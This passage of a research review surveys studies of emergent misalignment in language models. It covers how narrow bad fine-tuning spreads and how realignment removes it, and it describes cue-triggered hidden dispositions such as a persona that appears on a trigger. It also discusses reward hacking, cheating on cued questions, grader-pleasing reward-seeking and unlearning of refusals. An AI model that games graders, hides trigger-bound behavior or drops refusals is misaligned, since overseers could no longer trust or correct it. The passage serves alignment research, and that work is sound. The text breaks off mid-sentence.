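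The effect does not depend on code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They also found it in a version of GPT-4o without safety training and after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers.

### Both directions on one grid

In the random-label experiments, training often failed to remove a skill on new questions. Those experiments differ from the ones above in almost every way, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that bad behavior spreads while removal stays local. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) tested both inducing and removing a disposition with the same models and prompts.

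The researchers crossed three domains (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing) to make 12 cells. Every prompt had a good answer and a bad one. They fine-tuned a model on the bad answers from a single cell, then tested it on all 12 cells and on 240 other prompts from 29 subjects. A response counted as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so incoherent responses did not count.

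Misalignment spread easily from one domain to another and less easily from one task to another. A model trained on bad medical tutoring also tutored badly in finance and sports, but it was less likely to mislead when writing summaries than when tutoring. The exception was advice and tutoring, where training on bad examples of one strongly affected the other. Askin and colleagues think this is because both tasks let the model tell a user directly what to do.

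They found the same pattern in a small model that they trained from scratch on an artificial language, which let them control how similar the domains and tasks were. Misalignment stayed substantial across domains when the task stayed the same, but fell sharply when the task changed, even when the domains were similar.

The pattern is an average, and individual combinations of task and subject can depart from it. In one experiment, researchers misaligned a teacher model on medical tutoring, then trained a student model to match its output probabilities. The student gave misaligned answers to 74.8% of prompts for medical advice, 45.2% of prompts for financial tutoring and 25.8% of prompts for sports summaries, so changing the subject reduced misalignment more than changing the task did. Low rates on summaries also partly reflect the task itself, because a model can hardly write a harmful summary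 of a mathematical passage without making it incoherent.

Removal spread more evenly than induction on this grid. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned each misaligned model on the good answers from every cell in turn, a process called *realignment*. Training on most cells reduced misalignment on the 240 broader prompts to near zero, whichever task had caused it. Good sports summaries could therefore repair a model that bad medical advice had corrupted.

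Experiments with teacher models support the same conclusion. In Llama 3.1 8B, teachers that gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time raised their students' rate from 6.7% to between 57.6% and 71.5%, depending on the training method. When the researchers paired misaligned students with aligned teachers, every method returned the students almost to the original model's rate. The comparison favors realignment somewhat, because the researchers deleted openly misaligned answers from the data for two of the three methods of spreading misalignment. But even without this filter, the third method raised the students' rate to only 67.2%.

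Askin and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry exists because the models had already received extensive safety training, so good behavior had been trained earlier and more thoroughly. Inducing and removing a disposition may also act on some of the same features inside a network. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that steering single internal features induced misalignment of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models almost back to baseline.

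### What realignment leaves behind

Realignment can need very little data. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Afterward, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. After training on a similar amount of correct health advice instead, 0.5% were.

However, the two repairs affected the original bad habit differently. After further training, the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that repair from another domain mainly suppresses the habit's spread. A developer could therefore see no misbehavior on general questions while the model still did the specific thing it had been taught to do.

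An average near zero can also hide changes in particular behaviors. On a wider set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that some kinds of misbehavior had not fully returned to their original level after 180 training steps. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which measures eight behaviors separately, finds that models with a low overall rate can still have large shifts in individual behaviors. The near-zero rates on Askin and colleagues' grid are also averages, so they are good evidence about the overall disposition but weaker evidence about each behavior.

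Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how quickly realignment happens and how long it lasts. They trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice on the same questions, then on the risky advice again. The model realigned within 40 examples and stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the second round did misalign the model again. They conclude that the apparent rapid realignment largely disappears when length is controlled. Their behavioral test used only eight questions, with 50 answers to each, and most of the work used one dataset and one model. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt any realignment result in which the good and bad answers differ in style as well as content.

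### Misalignment that appears only near the bad data

A realigned model can also pass the usual tests but fail on prompts that resemble the data that made it misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with several methods meant to prevent or repair emergent misalignment, then asked the models general questions with and without a cue from the bad data. One cue was an instruction to answer in a template that looks like Python code.

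| Training | Cue | Misaligned without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes (GPT-4o) | Question mentions a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| Good chats with 20% insecure code (GPT-4o) | Code template | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Good chats with 20% insecure code (GPT-4.1) | Code template | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats (GPT-4o) | Code template | Near zero | 0.41% |
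| Insecure code requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Question framed as class material | Near zero | 7.1% |

In the second and third rows, the model was trained on good and bad data together. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o hardly misbehaved without the template. The good chats had taught it when to behave well, but the bad disposition remained for prompts that looked like programming.

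Only the fourth row tests removal, because there the model was trained on the good data after the bad data. With the template, about one answer in 240 was misaligned, roughly ten times the rate without it, and most of these answers were to two of the eight questions. Later training therefore removed nearly all of this model's misalignment, even on prompts that resembled the bad data. Removal was less complete in the reward-hacking experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, where safety training on chats left a model misaligned in agentic tasks. That model had acquired its disposition through reinforcement learning on real coding problems, which may have made it harder to remove.

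The last row qualifies the result of one of the original controls, in which models trained on insecure code meant for teaching had seemed unaffected. GPT-4.1 trained this way gave misaligned answers when a question resembled the training requests, while GPT-4o did so in only 0.3% of cases.

Inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behavior during training, can also make a behavior depend on a cue. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography without naming him, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the special format of those answers. They then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" added. In nine of ten runs, the new models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler in the same test, but they did so almost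 every time the instruction was present. They also claimed to be Hitler at a substantial rate when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The models had apparently linked the persona to the instruction's wording more than to its meaning.

### When good data strengthens the effect of bad data

Adding good examples can even strengthen a hidden disposition. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 970 examples in which an assistant games the grading of a harmless task, always under an inoculation prompt. The model gave misaligned answers under that prompt 6.7% of the time, about as often as before training. When they replaced four fifths of the bad examples with the original model's good answers, given under an ordinary prompt, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the ordinary prompt did not change.

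The effect was stronger in another of their experiments. The researchers instructed Qwen3 8B to speak only German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A copy of the model trained on only those lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without that instruction, the trained copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

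Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. Suppose the model predicts a trait from two features. Let $t$ be 1 if the prompt contains the training task and $g$ be 1 if it contains the trigger, such as the name Michael:

$$\text{trait} = w_t\,t + w_g\,g.$$

In the bad data, the task feature $t$ and the trigger feature $g$ are both always 1, so any weights with $w_t + w_g = 1$ fit equally well. *Regularization*, a preference for solutions with small weights, favors putting most of the weight on the task. The model then shows little of the trait on a new question that has the trigger but not the task. Adding good examples of the same task without the trigger, where $t = 1$, $g = 0$ and the trait is absent, pushes $w_t$ toward zero. The weight then has to go on the trigger, so the model shows the trait whenever the trigger is present.

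This happens only when the good data resembles the bad data, and unrelated instructions did not produce the effect on their own. Unlearning can go wrong in a similar way. Ren and colleagues' models failed on questions containing "please" because the word was unusually common in the forget set.

### When the removed behavior is refusal

In emergent misalignment, training adds a disposition whose effects spread. Removing a good disposition can have equally wide effects. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) used NPO to make models stop refusing requests in one domain. A developer might want this for a medical or security tool that has to discuss subjects other chatbots avoid.

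The forget set contained the model's own refusals of either cybersecurity or public safety requests. The researchers measured refusals to harmful or sensitive prompts in seven domains. Each table cell gives the percentage of requests that Mistral 7B refused, followed by the percentage for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Domain tested | Original | Cybersecurity refusals unlearned | Safety refusals unlearned | Safety refusals unlearned, with retain set |
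|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 / 93 | 6 / 10 | 10 / 13 | 70 / 55 |
| Safety | 94 / 98 | 64 / 91 | 37 / 18 | 41 / 16 |
| Bias | 97 / 100 | 95 / 95 | 40 / 62 | 57 / 70 |
| Toxicity | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 97 / 71 | 94 / 83 |
| Medical and legal | 46 / 42 | 40 / 42 | 17 / 33 | 26 / 38 |
| Privacy | 28 / 32 | 28 / 32 | 10 / 25 | 18 / 25 |
| Sensitive content | 23 / 35 | 24 / 25 | 17 / 7 | 33 / 12 |

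Unlearning cybersecurity refusals mostly affected that domain, although Mistral's safety refusals also fell by 30 points. Unlearning safety refusals with the same method reduced refusals in almost every domain. In both models, it left fewer refusals in cybersecurity than in safety, the targeted domain.

The breadth of the target probably explains part of this. The "safety" set drew requests from four general collections of harmful prompts, which the researchers had a model sort by subject, while the cybersecurity set came from one benchmark. The effect also tended to spread more between domains whose internal representations in the model overlapped more.

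The study also allows a fairly direct comparison of removal with induction. Mushtaq and colleagues fine-tuned the same models to give harmful answers, which aims for the same result by teaching compliance instead of unlearning refusal. The effects spread about as widely as those of unlearning. In Mistral, refusals on bias fell to 40% after unlearning safety refusals and to 45% after fine-tuning on harmful answers. In Qwen, they fell to 62% after unlearning and to 35% after fine-tuning, so the effects of fine-tuning spread further in that model.

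A retain set with refusals from the other domains reversed some of the loss. Cybersecurity refusals recovered fully in Mistral and about halfway in Qwen, but refusals on bias remained far below the original level in both. The researchers chose the best of three ratios of retained to forgotten examples, so a developer who picks a ratio without comparing several might get worse results.

Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread emergent misalignment, but it differs from what Betley's team found. Mushtaq's models complied with more harmful requests, while Betley's models, trained on insecure code, gave harmful answers to innocent ones. Safety unlearning also removed some unnecessary refusals, cutting the share of harmless XSTest questions that Qwen refused from 52% to 11%.

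### Blocking the spread but not the lesson

Complying with harmful requests and volunteering harm seem to rely on different weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, a later version of their pruning study, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent emergent misalignment by pruning a sparse set of weights before the harmful fine-tuning.

They chose which weights to prune as they had for harmful answers, but scored the weights on answers from a model already fine-tuned on bad advice in one field (medicine, extreme sports or risky finance). They pruned those weights from the original model before fine-tuning it on bad advice. To measure the spread, they counted only misaligned answers outside the field of that advice.

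Pruning substantially reduced misalignment in every model and field, yet the models still learned to give the bad advice itself. Pruning weights chosen using one field usually also reduced the misalignment that came from another. Removing random weights did not help, and neither did removing the weights that support answers to harmful requests.

So the tendency to spread appears partly separable from the learned behavior that causes it. This matters because, according to an argument by Soligo and colleagues cited in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), training may induce broad misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one task. The pruning experiment made the narrow version more likely, but it tested only prevention. Orgad and colleagues did not test whether deleting the same weights would repair a model that was already misaligned. The result also suggests that unlearning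 harmful answers does not protect against emergent misalignment.

### How long does the suppression last?

Most of the studies of realignment stop once the bad behavior is gone. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also measured whether the behavior returned and what else the model lost. The researchers built two kinds of misbehaving model. One cheats on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contains a cue, such as a claim that a senior researcher has given the answer, and otherwise answers normally. The other was trained on insecure code and misbehaves on many open-ended questions.

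They compared several ways to suppress each behavior, including fine-tuning on good answers and gradient ascent on bad ones. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. With $r_i$ for the reward of answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation within the group, training makes an answer more likely in proportion to

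$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

The researchers' method, PEARL, adds a second kind of starting point. It records bad answers from the misbehaving model, cuts them off at random points, and has the model in training continue from there. Only the continuation earns a reward. The model therefore practices recovering from an answer that has started to go wrong, which it would rarely do if it always started from the beginning.

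For the cheating model, the main measure is the share of its correct answers that the cue made it change to the suggested wrong option. The table shows this rate and the model's accuracy on questions without a cue.

| Method | GPT OSS 20B, misled by cue | Accuracy | Qwen3 4B, misled by cue | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 57.5% | 19.8% | 53.8% |
| Trained to cheat | 70.3% | 45.5% | 71.9% | 46.8% |
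| Fine-tuning | 5.9% | 57.2% | 3.9% | 47.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7% | 56.8% | 0.6% | 39.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 25.1% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 58.7% | 1.6% | 49.7% |

Gradient ascent appears to work best on Qwen only because it stopped the model from answering questions properly, and so from cheating. With a cue in the prompt, the model gave the right answer only 0.7% of the time. GRPO failed on the same model. It worked better after a short round of fine-tuning on good answers, but accuracy fell.

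Even before they were trained to cheat, the models followed the cue on a fifth to a quarter of the questions. Undoing that training would only have returned them to that level. Fine-tuning and PEARL brought them well below it, so these methods also suppressed part of the models' original tendency to follow the cue.

The researchers had no cue to train against for the model that misbehaved broadly, so they used 500 general safety examples written by Claude Opus. Fine-tuning GPT OSS 20B on these reduced misaligned answers from 29.5% to 3.8%, which agrees with the finding that realignment does not need data resembling what caused the misalignment. With a short round of fine-tuning, GRPO left 3.2% of answers misaligned and PEARL left 1.0%. Without it, they left 0.3% and 0.1%, so the two methods hardly differ in how well they suppress the behavior at first.

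The repaired models differed more when He and colleagues trained them on insecure code again. After 18,000 examples, misalignment had risen to 14.8% in the fine-tuned model and 6.3% in the GRPO model, but it stayed under 2% in the PEARL model. Training on unrelated reasoning problems hardly brought the misalignment back. GPT-4o-mini both provided the rewards and judged the results, which could favor the two reinforcement learning methods, although the researchers also ran checks with other judges.

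Suppressed cheating returned more readily than broad misalignment did. After training on 2,000 new cheating examples, GPT OSS 20B followed the cue on 21.8% of questions if PEARL had been used to suppress cheating, and on about 36% if fine-tuning or GRPO had been used. On Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning held up better than PEARL. Training on unrelated reasoning problems also raised cheating in the fine-tuned GPT OSS model, from 5.9% to 11.1%. We can't conclude from these rates that a narrow behavior is inherently harder to suppress permanently, because the new examples taught cheating directly, while insecure code produces broad misalignment only as a side effect.

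PEARL also did the least damage to other abilities in the broad case. The repaired model scored 53.3% on multiple-choice questions, compared with 55.2% for the original model, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score more.

### Unlearning one of two linked behaviors

Training a model on one behavior can bring out another because the model has learned to associate the two. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, created such links deliberately. They trained models on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about an invented character with two behaviors. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. After training on the documents alone, the models showed little or none of either behavior.

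The researchers then fine-tuned the models to explain science like a rubber duck, using examples that never mentioned friendship. The models began urging users to let their friendships fade. Across three characters and two models, the second behavior appeared in 23% to 93% of responses to questions that invited it. It never appeared in models given the same fine-tuning without the documents. It rarely appeared when the fine-tuning taught a different behavior, such as explaining science like an ordinary teacher.

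Links can also form chains. When other documents described a character who discourages friendship and recommends whisky, training on the rubber-duck style alone made the model recommend whisky 64% of the time, even though no document mentioned both the duck and the whisky.

To break a link between two behaviors, Hahm and colleagues applied NPO to the second behavior before fine-tuning the models on the first. The forget set contained 1,000 questions with answers that showed the second behavior. After fine-tuning, the models still learned the first behavior, but the second did not appear for any of the three characters. So unlearning can remove a tendency that a model has not yet shown, and the removal can survive later training that would otherwise have brought it out.

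The experiment provides less evidence on whether removal also spreads along a link. Unlearning the dislike of friendship might have weakened the rubber-duck style too, but the next step trained the models directly on that style, which would have hidden any weakening. The method also requires a developer to know what the hidden unwanted behavior is. If the connection runs through a chain of links, the developer might not find it by reading any one document.

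### Three different starting points

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies arises because the models they compare started in different states. A model learns to judge grammar or answer science questions from a vast amount of text during its original training. Developers who try to remove such a skill can't return to an earlier version of the model that was capable but lacked it. Random-label training tries to remove skills of this kind, so its patchy results are poor evidence about how realignment will go.

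Restoring a lost default is much easier. The models in the realignment studies had spent far longer learning to behave well than learning to behave badly, and a few hundred good examples were often enough to bring the old behavior back. Unlearning refusal may also restore an older default, because a model complied with most requests before safety training taught it to refuse. If so, the wide spread that Mushtaq and colleagues saw was partly a return to that earlier behavior. They did not test this, and it would not explain why unlearning cybersecurity refusals spread so much less.

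Training on insecure code gives a model a new disposition that spreads widely but unevenly, depending on the task and on cues in the prompt. Comparing this spread with that of realignment suggests that removing a disposition spreads at least as widely as inducing one. Comparing it with that of random-label forgetting suggests that removal spreads less widely, but random-label forgetting removes a skill rather than a disposition.

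Behavioral unlearning mostly targets dispositions that models pick up in ordinary training, such as sycophancy, and neither comparison covers these well. They are original to the model, as a skill is, but may be as easy to shift as a persona. Some evidence is encouraging. Tang and Khanna trained QwQ-32B against lies told in a role, which also removed most of its sycophantic deception, and He and colleagues pushed cue-following below its original level. A direct test would unlearn sycophancy on one cell of a grid like Askin and colleagues', induce it on the same cell in a model that lacks it, and compare how far each change spreads.

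## Why does removal reach some prompts and tasks but not others?

A language model uses the same weights for all its answers, so a training step on one prompt also changes its answers to other prompts. A short calculation gives an approximate rule for how much those answers change.

### How a step on one prompt changes another

Suppose a training step lowers the log-probability of an unwanted response $y$ to a prompt $x$. With $\eta$ for the size of the step, the weights $\theta$ change by

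$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ lists how sensitive the log-probability is to each weight. If the step is small, the log-probability of any other response $y'$ to any other prompt $x'$ changes by its own gradient times the change in the weights:

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx -\eta\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x'),\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big\rangle.$$

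The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists weight by weight and adds the results. If both responses depend on the same weights in the same direction, the inner product is positive and $y'$ becomes less likely too. If the inner product is zero, the step doesn't change how likely $y'$ is, and if it is negative, $y'$ becomes more likely.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) studies how learning one example changes a model's predictions on others by splitting that change into factors. One factor measures how similar the two examples are to the model, and another gives the direction and strength with which the loss pushes the predictions. When a small network was trained on handwritten digits, learning the 4s also made it more likely to predict a 9, because the two digits look alike.

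In a language model, the similarity factor depends on the responses as well as the prompts. This could explain the ripple effect, where the adversarial prompts looked nothing alike but the harmful answers had much in common. The ripple study compared hidden states rather than gradients, so it doesn't confirm this explanation.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same decomposition to over-refusal. It considers only the first token of the answer, on the grounds that this token largely determines whether the model refuses. This simplification suits refusals better than it suits Safe Unlearning, which lowered probabilities throughout the harmful answers.

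The rule holds for one small step, but unlearning takes hundreds. The effects of those steps can simply be added together only if the gradients stay roughly the same throughout. Ren and Sutherland note that the similarity factor usually changes slowly when the learning rate is low.

### A toy case

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Let a model decide whether to agree with a user. It represents each prompt $x$ as a list of features $\phi(x)$ of length 1, and its weights $w$ give a score, or logit:

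$$z(x) = w \cdot \phi(x), \qquad P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z(x)}}.$$

At first the logit is 2 on every prompt, so the model agrees 88% of the time. Developers then train it on one prompt with a wrong guess until the logit there is −4 and the model agrees 2% of the time. Each training step moves the weights along that prompt's features, so the total change is $-6\,\phi(x)$. On another prompt whose features have an inner product (overlap) of $s$ with the trained prompt's features, the logit becomes $2 - 6s$.

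A benign prompt, where the user's guess is right, suffers along with the others. To protect it, developers can add it as a retain example and hold its logit at 2. With $\phi_f$ for the features of the forget prompt and $\phi_b$ for those of the benign one, which overlap by 0.5, the smallest change in the weights that satisfies both demands is

$$\Delta w = -8\,\phi_f + 4\,\phi_b.$$

| Prompt | Overlap with forget prompt | Overlap with benign prompt | Agrees before | After unlearning | With retain example |
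|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained wrong guess | 1 | 0.5 | 88% | 2% | 2% |
| Similar wrong guess | 0.8 | 0.7 | 88% | 6% | 17% |
| User proud of a bad manuscript | 0.2 | 0.1 | 88% | 69% | 69% |
| User's guess is right | 0.5 | 1 | 88% | 27% | 88% |

The retain example fully protects the benign prompt, but removal now works less well on the similar wrong guess. That loss depends on how much the wrong guess resembles the benign prompt. With an overlap of 0.4 instead of 0.7, it would have stayed at 6%.

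Developers could instead reduce agreement about the manuscript by training the model harder. If they drove the logit on the trained prompt to −20 without a retain example, the model would agree about the manuscript only 8% of the time, but it would also almost never agree with a user who was right. Mushtaq and colleagues saw a similar side effect when they unlearned refusals in Qwen2.5 7B. The longer they trained, the further the model's first token drifted from the original model's in domains they had not targeted, so they stopped early.

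In the toy model, induction and removal spread equally. If the model starts at a logit of −2 and training raises the trained prompt to 4, every logit moves as far as before, in the opposite direction. The similar prompt ends at 94% and the manuscript at 31%, compared with 6% and 69% after removal. So if removing a behavior spreads more or less widely than inducing it, overlap alone can't explain the difference.

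### Checking overlap against the experiments

In the toy model, forgetting should spread less with random labels than with suppression. Random labels push a two-way choice only to even odds, so the logit stops at 0 on the trained prompt and at $2 - 2s$ on an unseen one, which is still above zero for any overlap $s$ below 1. A test that records only which option the model prefers would therefore show no forgetting on new questions, much as happened with easy science questions.

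This explanation fits poorly with the results from flipped labels, which push the model well past even odds. If training on flipped labels took the trained question to −4, the model's preference would reverse on every question with an overlap above one third. But when Zhang and colleagues trained on wrong answers, removal carried over poorly in the same tasks as before. Either questions within those tasks overlap very little, or a fixed set of features poorly describes what the network learned.

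Zhang and colleagues found that tasks with less varied hidden states are easier to forget, which fits the overlap account. But this is a correlation across about twenty tasks, and it disappears among individual questions within a task. They suspect that other, unidentified effects dominate at that level.

Overlap may also explain why the test task mattered more than the training task. Suppose fine-tuning on any task $i$ moves the weights mostly along one shared direction $u$, by an amount $\alpha_i$. The damage to test example $j$ is then roughly $\alpha_i$ times the inner product of $u$ with that example's gradient. This is Jin and Ren's formula, which multiplies one number for the training task by one for the test example. On this reading, overlap determines what the model forgets, but has little to do with whether two questions share a subject.

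The best causal evidence that different kinds of harm rely on shared weights comes from the pruning experiments, in which Orgad and colleagues deleted weights chosen for one kind of harm and saw other kinds decline. This shows that the weights are necessary but not that they are sufficient, and when the researchers kept only those weights and set the rest to zero, the model collapsed. The experiments also don't prove that unlearning by gradient steps works through the same weights.

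*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that with a method called GRAFT. During reinforcement learning, a monitor flags attempts in which the model cheats. Updates from flagged attempts go only into a designated set of added weights, which the researchers delete after training. The deletion can also prevent cheating that the monitor could not detect. This result is causal because the researchers controlled which weights the flagged attempts changed. It suggests that detected and undetected cheating have enough in common to be learned in the same weights. The models were small and the monitors simple, and the method has to be used while the model is learning the behavior.

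### Where the displaced probability goes

A suppression objective lowers the probability of one response, and since probabilities add up to 1, other responses must gain. Which ones gain follows from the arithmetic of the output layer. Consider a model that chooses among several replies and whose logits can move freely. One step of gradient ascent on reply $y$, which has probability $p_y$, changes the logits by

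$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\,p_j \quad \text{for every other reply } j.$$

A reply that is already likely therefore gets the biggest boost. Suppose a model affirms a user's wrong guess with probability 60%, gives vague flattery with probability 30% and corrects the user with probability 10%. After two steps with $\eta = 2$, the probabilities are 3%, 89% and 8%. The correction has become less likely, although the training did not target it.

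Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect* and prove that it occurs in logistic regression. The effect is stronger when the model already concentrates its probability on a few outputs, and when the suppressed response was already unlikely. They use it to explain why long training with DPO can make even the preferred response less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to gradient ascent in general and lists machine unlearning among its uses.

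A model usually assigns lower probability to responses written by someone else than to its own, so a forget set of such responses should make squeezing worse. Safe Unlearning used harmful answers from a different, uncensored model. Without the refusal term, the edited models answered harmful requests with meaningless repetition, a symptom that Ren and Sutherland say their framework helps explain. This suggests that using another model's answers made squeezing worse, but nobody repeated the experiment with the models' own harmful answers.

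Squeezing also makes removal less predictable on new prompts, because the displaced probability goes to whatever other responses were already likely there. For example, when Mushtaq and colleagues suppressed Qwen's refusals of safety requests by training a small add-on to the weights, the model refused in computer code instead of complying. They had to train all the weights to get it to comply.

Researchers can test whether naming a replacement helps by keeping the task the same and changing the objective. Tang and Khanna did this with deception. On QwQ, NPO and distillation both removed nearly all of the deception, but the model gave far more correct answers after distillation. This is a causal comparison of the two objectives, but it can't isolate squeezing because they also differ in other ways.

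A second comparison comes from Mushtaq and colleagues, who got models to comply with safety requests either by suppressing refusals or by teaching harmful answers to replace them. They ran each method with and without a retain set of refusals from other domains. The table shows how often the models refused in two of those domains, where refusals should have survived.

| Model and domain | Original | Refusals suppressed | With retain set | Harmful answers taught | With retain set |
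|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, cybersecurity | 67% | 10% | 70% | 17% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B, bias | 97% | 40% | 57% | 45% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, cybersecurity | 93% | 13% | 55% | 5% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, bias | 100% | 62% | 70% | 35% | 85% |

In all four rows, the retain set restored more refusals when training also taught a replacement answer. This may be because a model learns where to switch between two specified responses more easily than where to stop avoiding one. However, with a retain set, Qwen's MMLU score fell from 72% to 63% after training with taught answers, compared with 70% after suppression.

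### When NPO stops pushing

NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent but with a changing force. Let $p$ be the current probability of the unwanted response and $q$ its probability under the original model. Differentiating the NPO loss with respect to $\log p$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}}{\partial \log p} = \frac{2\,p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + q^{\beta}}.$$

The same derivative is always 1 for gradient ascent, but for NPO it starts at 1, where $p = q$, and shrinks toward zero as $p$ falls.

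The force fades faster for longer responses, because $p$ is a product over all the response's tokens. For a 300-token answer with $\beta = 0.1$, the force falls to 0.35 if every token becomes 5% less likely, and to 0.0025 if every token becomes 20% less likely. Tang and Khanna's examples included long passages of reasoning, which helps explain why their forget term had almost vanished by step 50.

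NPO's updates weaken once the *trained* responses become unlikely, whether or not the held-out ones have. In the toy case, its updates against the wrong guess would fade while the model still agreed about the manuscript 69% of the time. Gradient ascent would continue and eventually suppress that agreement too, along with everything else. Fading therefore limits the damage from removal, but it also limits how far removal spreads.

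Researchers have tested the effect of this fading force by changing $\beta$. In a small classification task, Zhang and colleagues, who proposed NPO, found that lowering $\beta$ brought the trade-off between forgetting and retaining closer to that of gradient ascent. On Tang and Khanna's models, the same change to $\beta$ worked well for QwQ but badly for R1. The fading force clearly matters, but no setting of $\beta$ has yet worked across models.

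*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) presents an economic model in which a principal trains an agent in some situations, and the agent carries over what it learned to others by adjusting a general bias. In this model, the best training over-corrects, going beyond what the trained situations themselves require, because that shifts the bias further and so improves behavior elsewhere. Safe Unlearning looks like over-correction of this kind, because it made harmful answers far less likely than they would be if the language model had never learned them.

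Over-correction helps only if the principal knows roughly what form the agent's bias can take. Gao and Wolitzky show that if any bias is possible, generalization loses its value to the principal, who should then just correct the situations it can reach. Developers are between these two cases, since they know a few things about how models generalize but can't list the possibilities.

### Retain data and the boundary of the change

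In the toy case, a retain example affects the weight change only because it overlaps with the forget prompt. This predicts that retain data protect benign behavior close to them and do little for other benign behavior. Results from experiments that vary the retain set are mostly consistent with this.

Tang and Khanna ran the cleanest ablation. They kept the forget set and targets the same and added benign system prompts to distillation, which restored nearly all of QwQ's secret-keeping. The damaged tool use in Nawal and colleagues' models fits the same pattern, but the evidence is weaker because nobody retrained those models with tool calls in the retain set to see whether the damage would disappear.

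A retain set can't protect one kind of prompt from unlearning aimed at another when their features overlap almost completely. Prompts with right and wrong user guesses probably overlap this much when the model can't answer the question, which would explain why PACT lowered agreement with correct users most on such questions.

### Why variety helps

Overlap also suggests why varied training data carry over further. The manuscript overlapped by only 0.2 with the one trained prompt, and the model still agreed about it 69% of the time. Suppose developers instead train on ten different prompts, each overlapping by 0.2 with the others and with the manuscript, and push them all to a logit of −4. The changes to what the prompts share add up, unlike the changes specific to each prompt, and the model now agrees about the manuscript 9% of the time.

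Part of that gain comes from more training, because moving ten prompts takes about 3.6 times as much total force as moving one. With the total force fixed, the manuscript's logit would move no further than before, but the trained prompts would move much less. The manuscript would then move 71% as much as the trained prompts, up from 20%. Training on varied prompts puts more of the change into what the prompts share and less into what is specific to each.

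*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with compute held fixed, favors strategies that work across environments. As the number of environments grows, a trick that works in only one of them is rewarded less often, while a general strategy is still rewarded in all of them.

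The general strategy is not necessarily a good one. Apollo Research's main concern is reward-seeking, where a model works out what the grader wants and does that, because this is rewarded almost everywhere. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, similarly finds that enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, even when it starts out rare. A developer who trains against sycophancy in many settings may therefore get a model that is honest in general, or one that is good at spotting what graders of sycophancy look for.

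In a causal test of varied wording by Chua and colleagues, training on 64 versions of one misleading suggestion reduced bias on other cues more than training on a single version did. Because the training was supervised, this result supports the overlap argument more directly than it supports Apollo Research's prediction. Jagadeesh and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with this pattern, because training on conversations about health alone also reduced deception and reward hacking. Perhaps conversations about one subject can still test honesty in varied ways.

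### Starting rates

A behavior's initial frequency affects how training changes it, most obviously in reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen or weaken what the model tries. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes this exact in a small model with a fixed set of prompts and responses. Let $s$ say how strongly each response shows a trait, and let $\omega_t$ be the factor by which update $t$ multiplies that response's probability. The average level of the trait, $T_t$, then follows the Price equation from population genetics:

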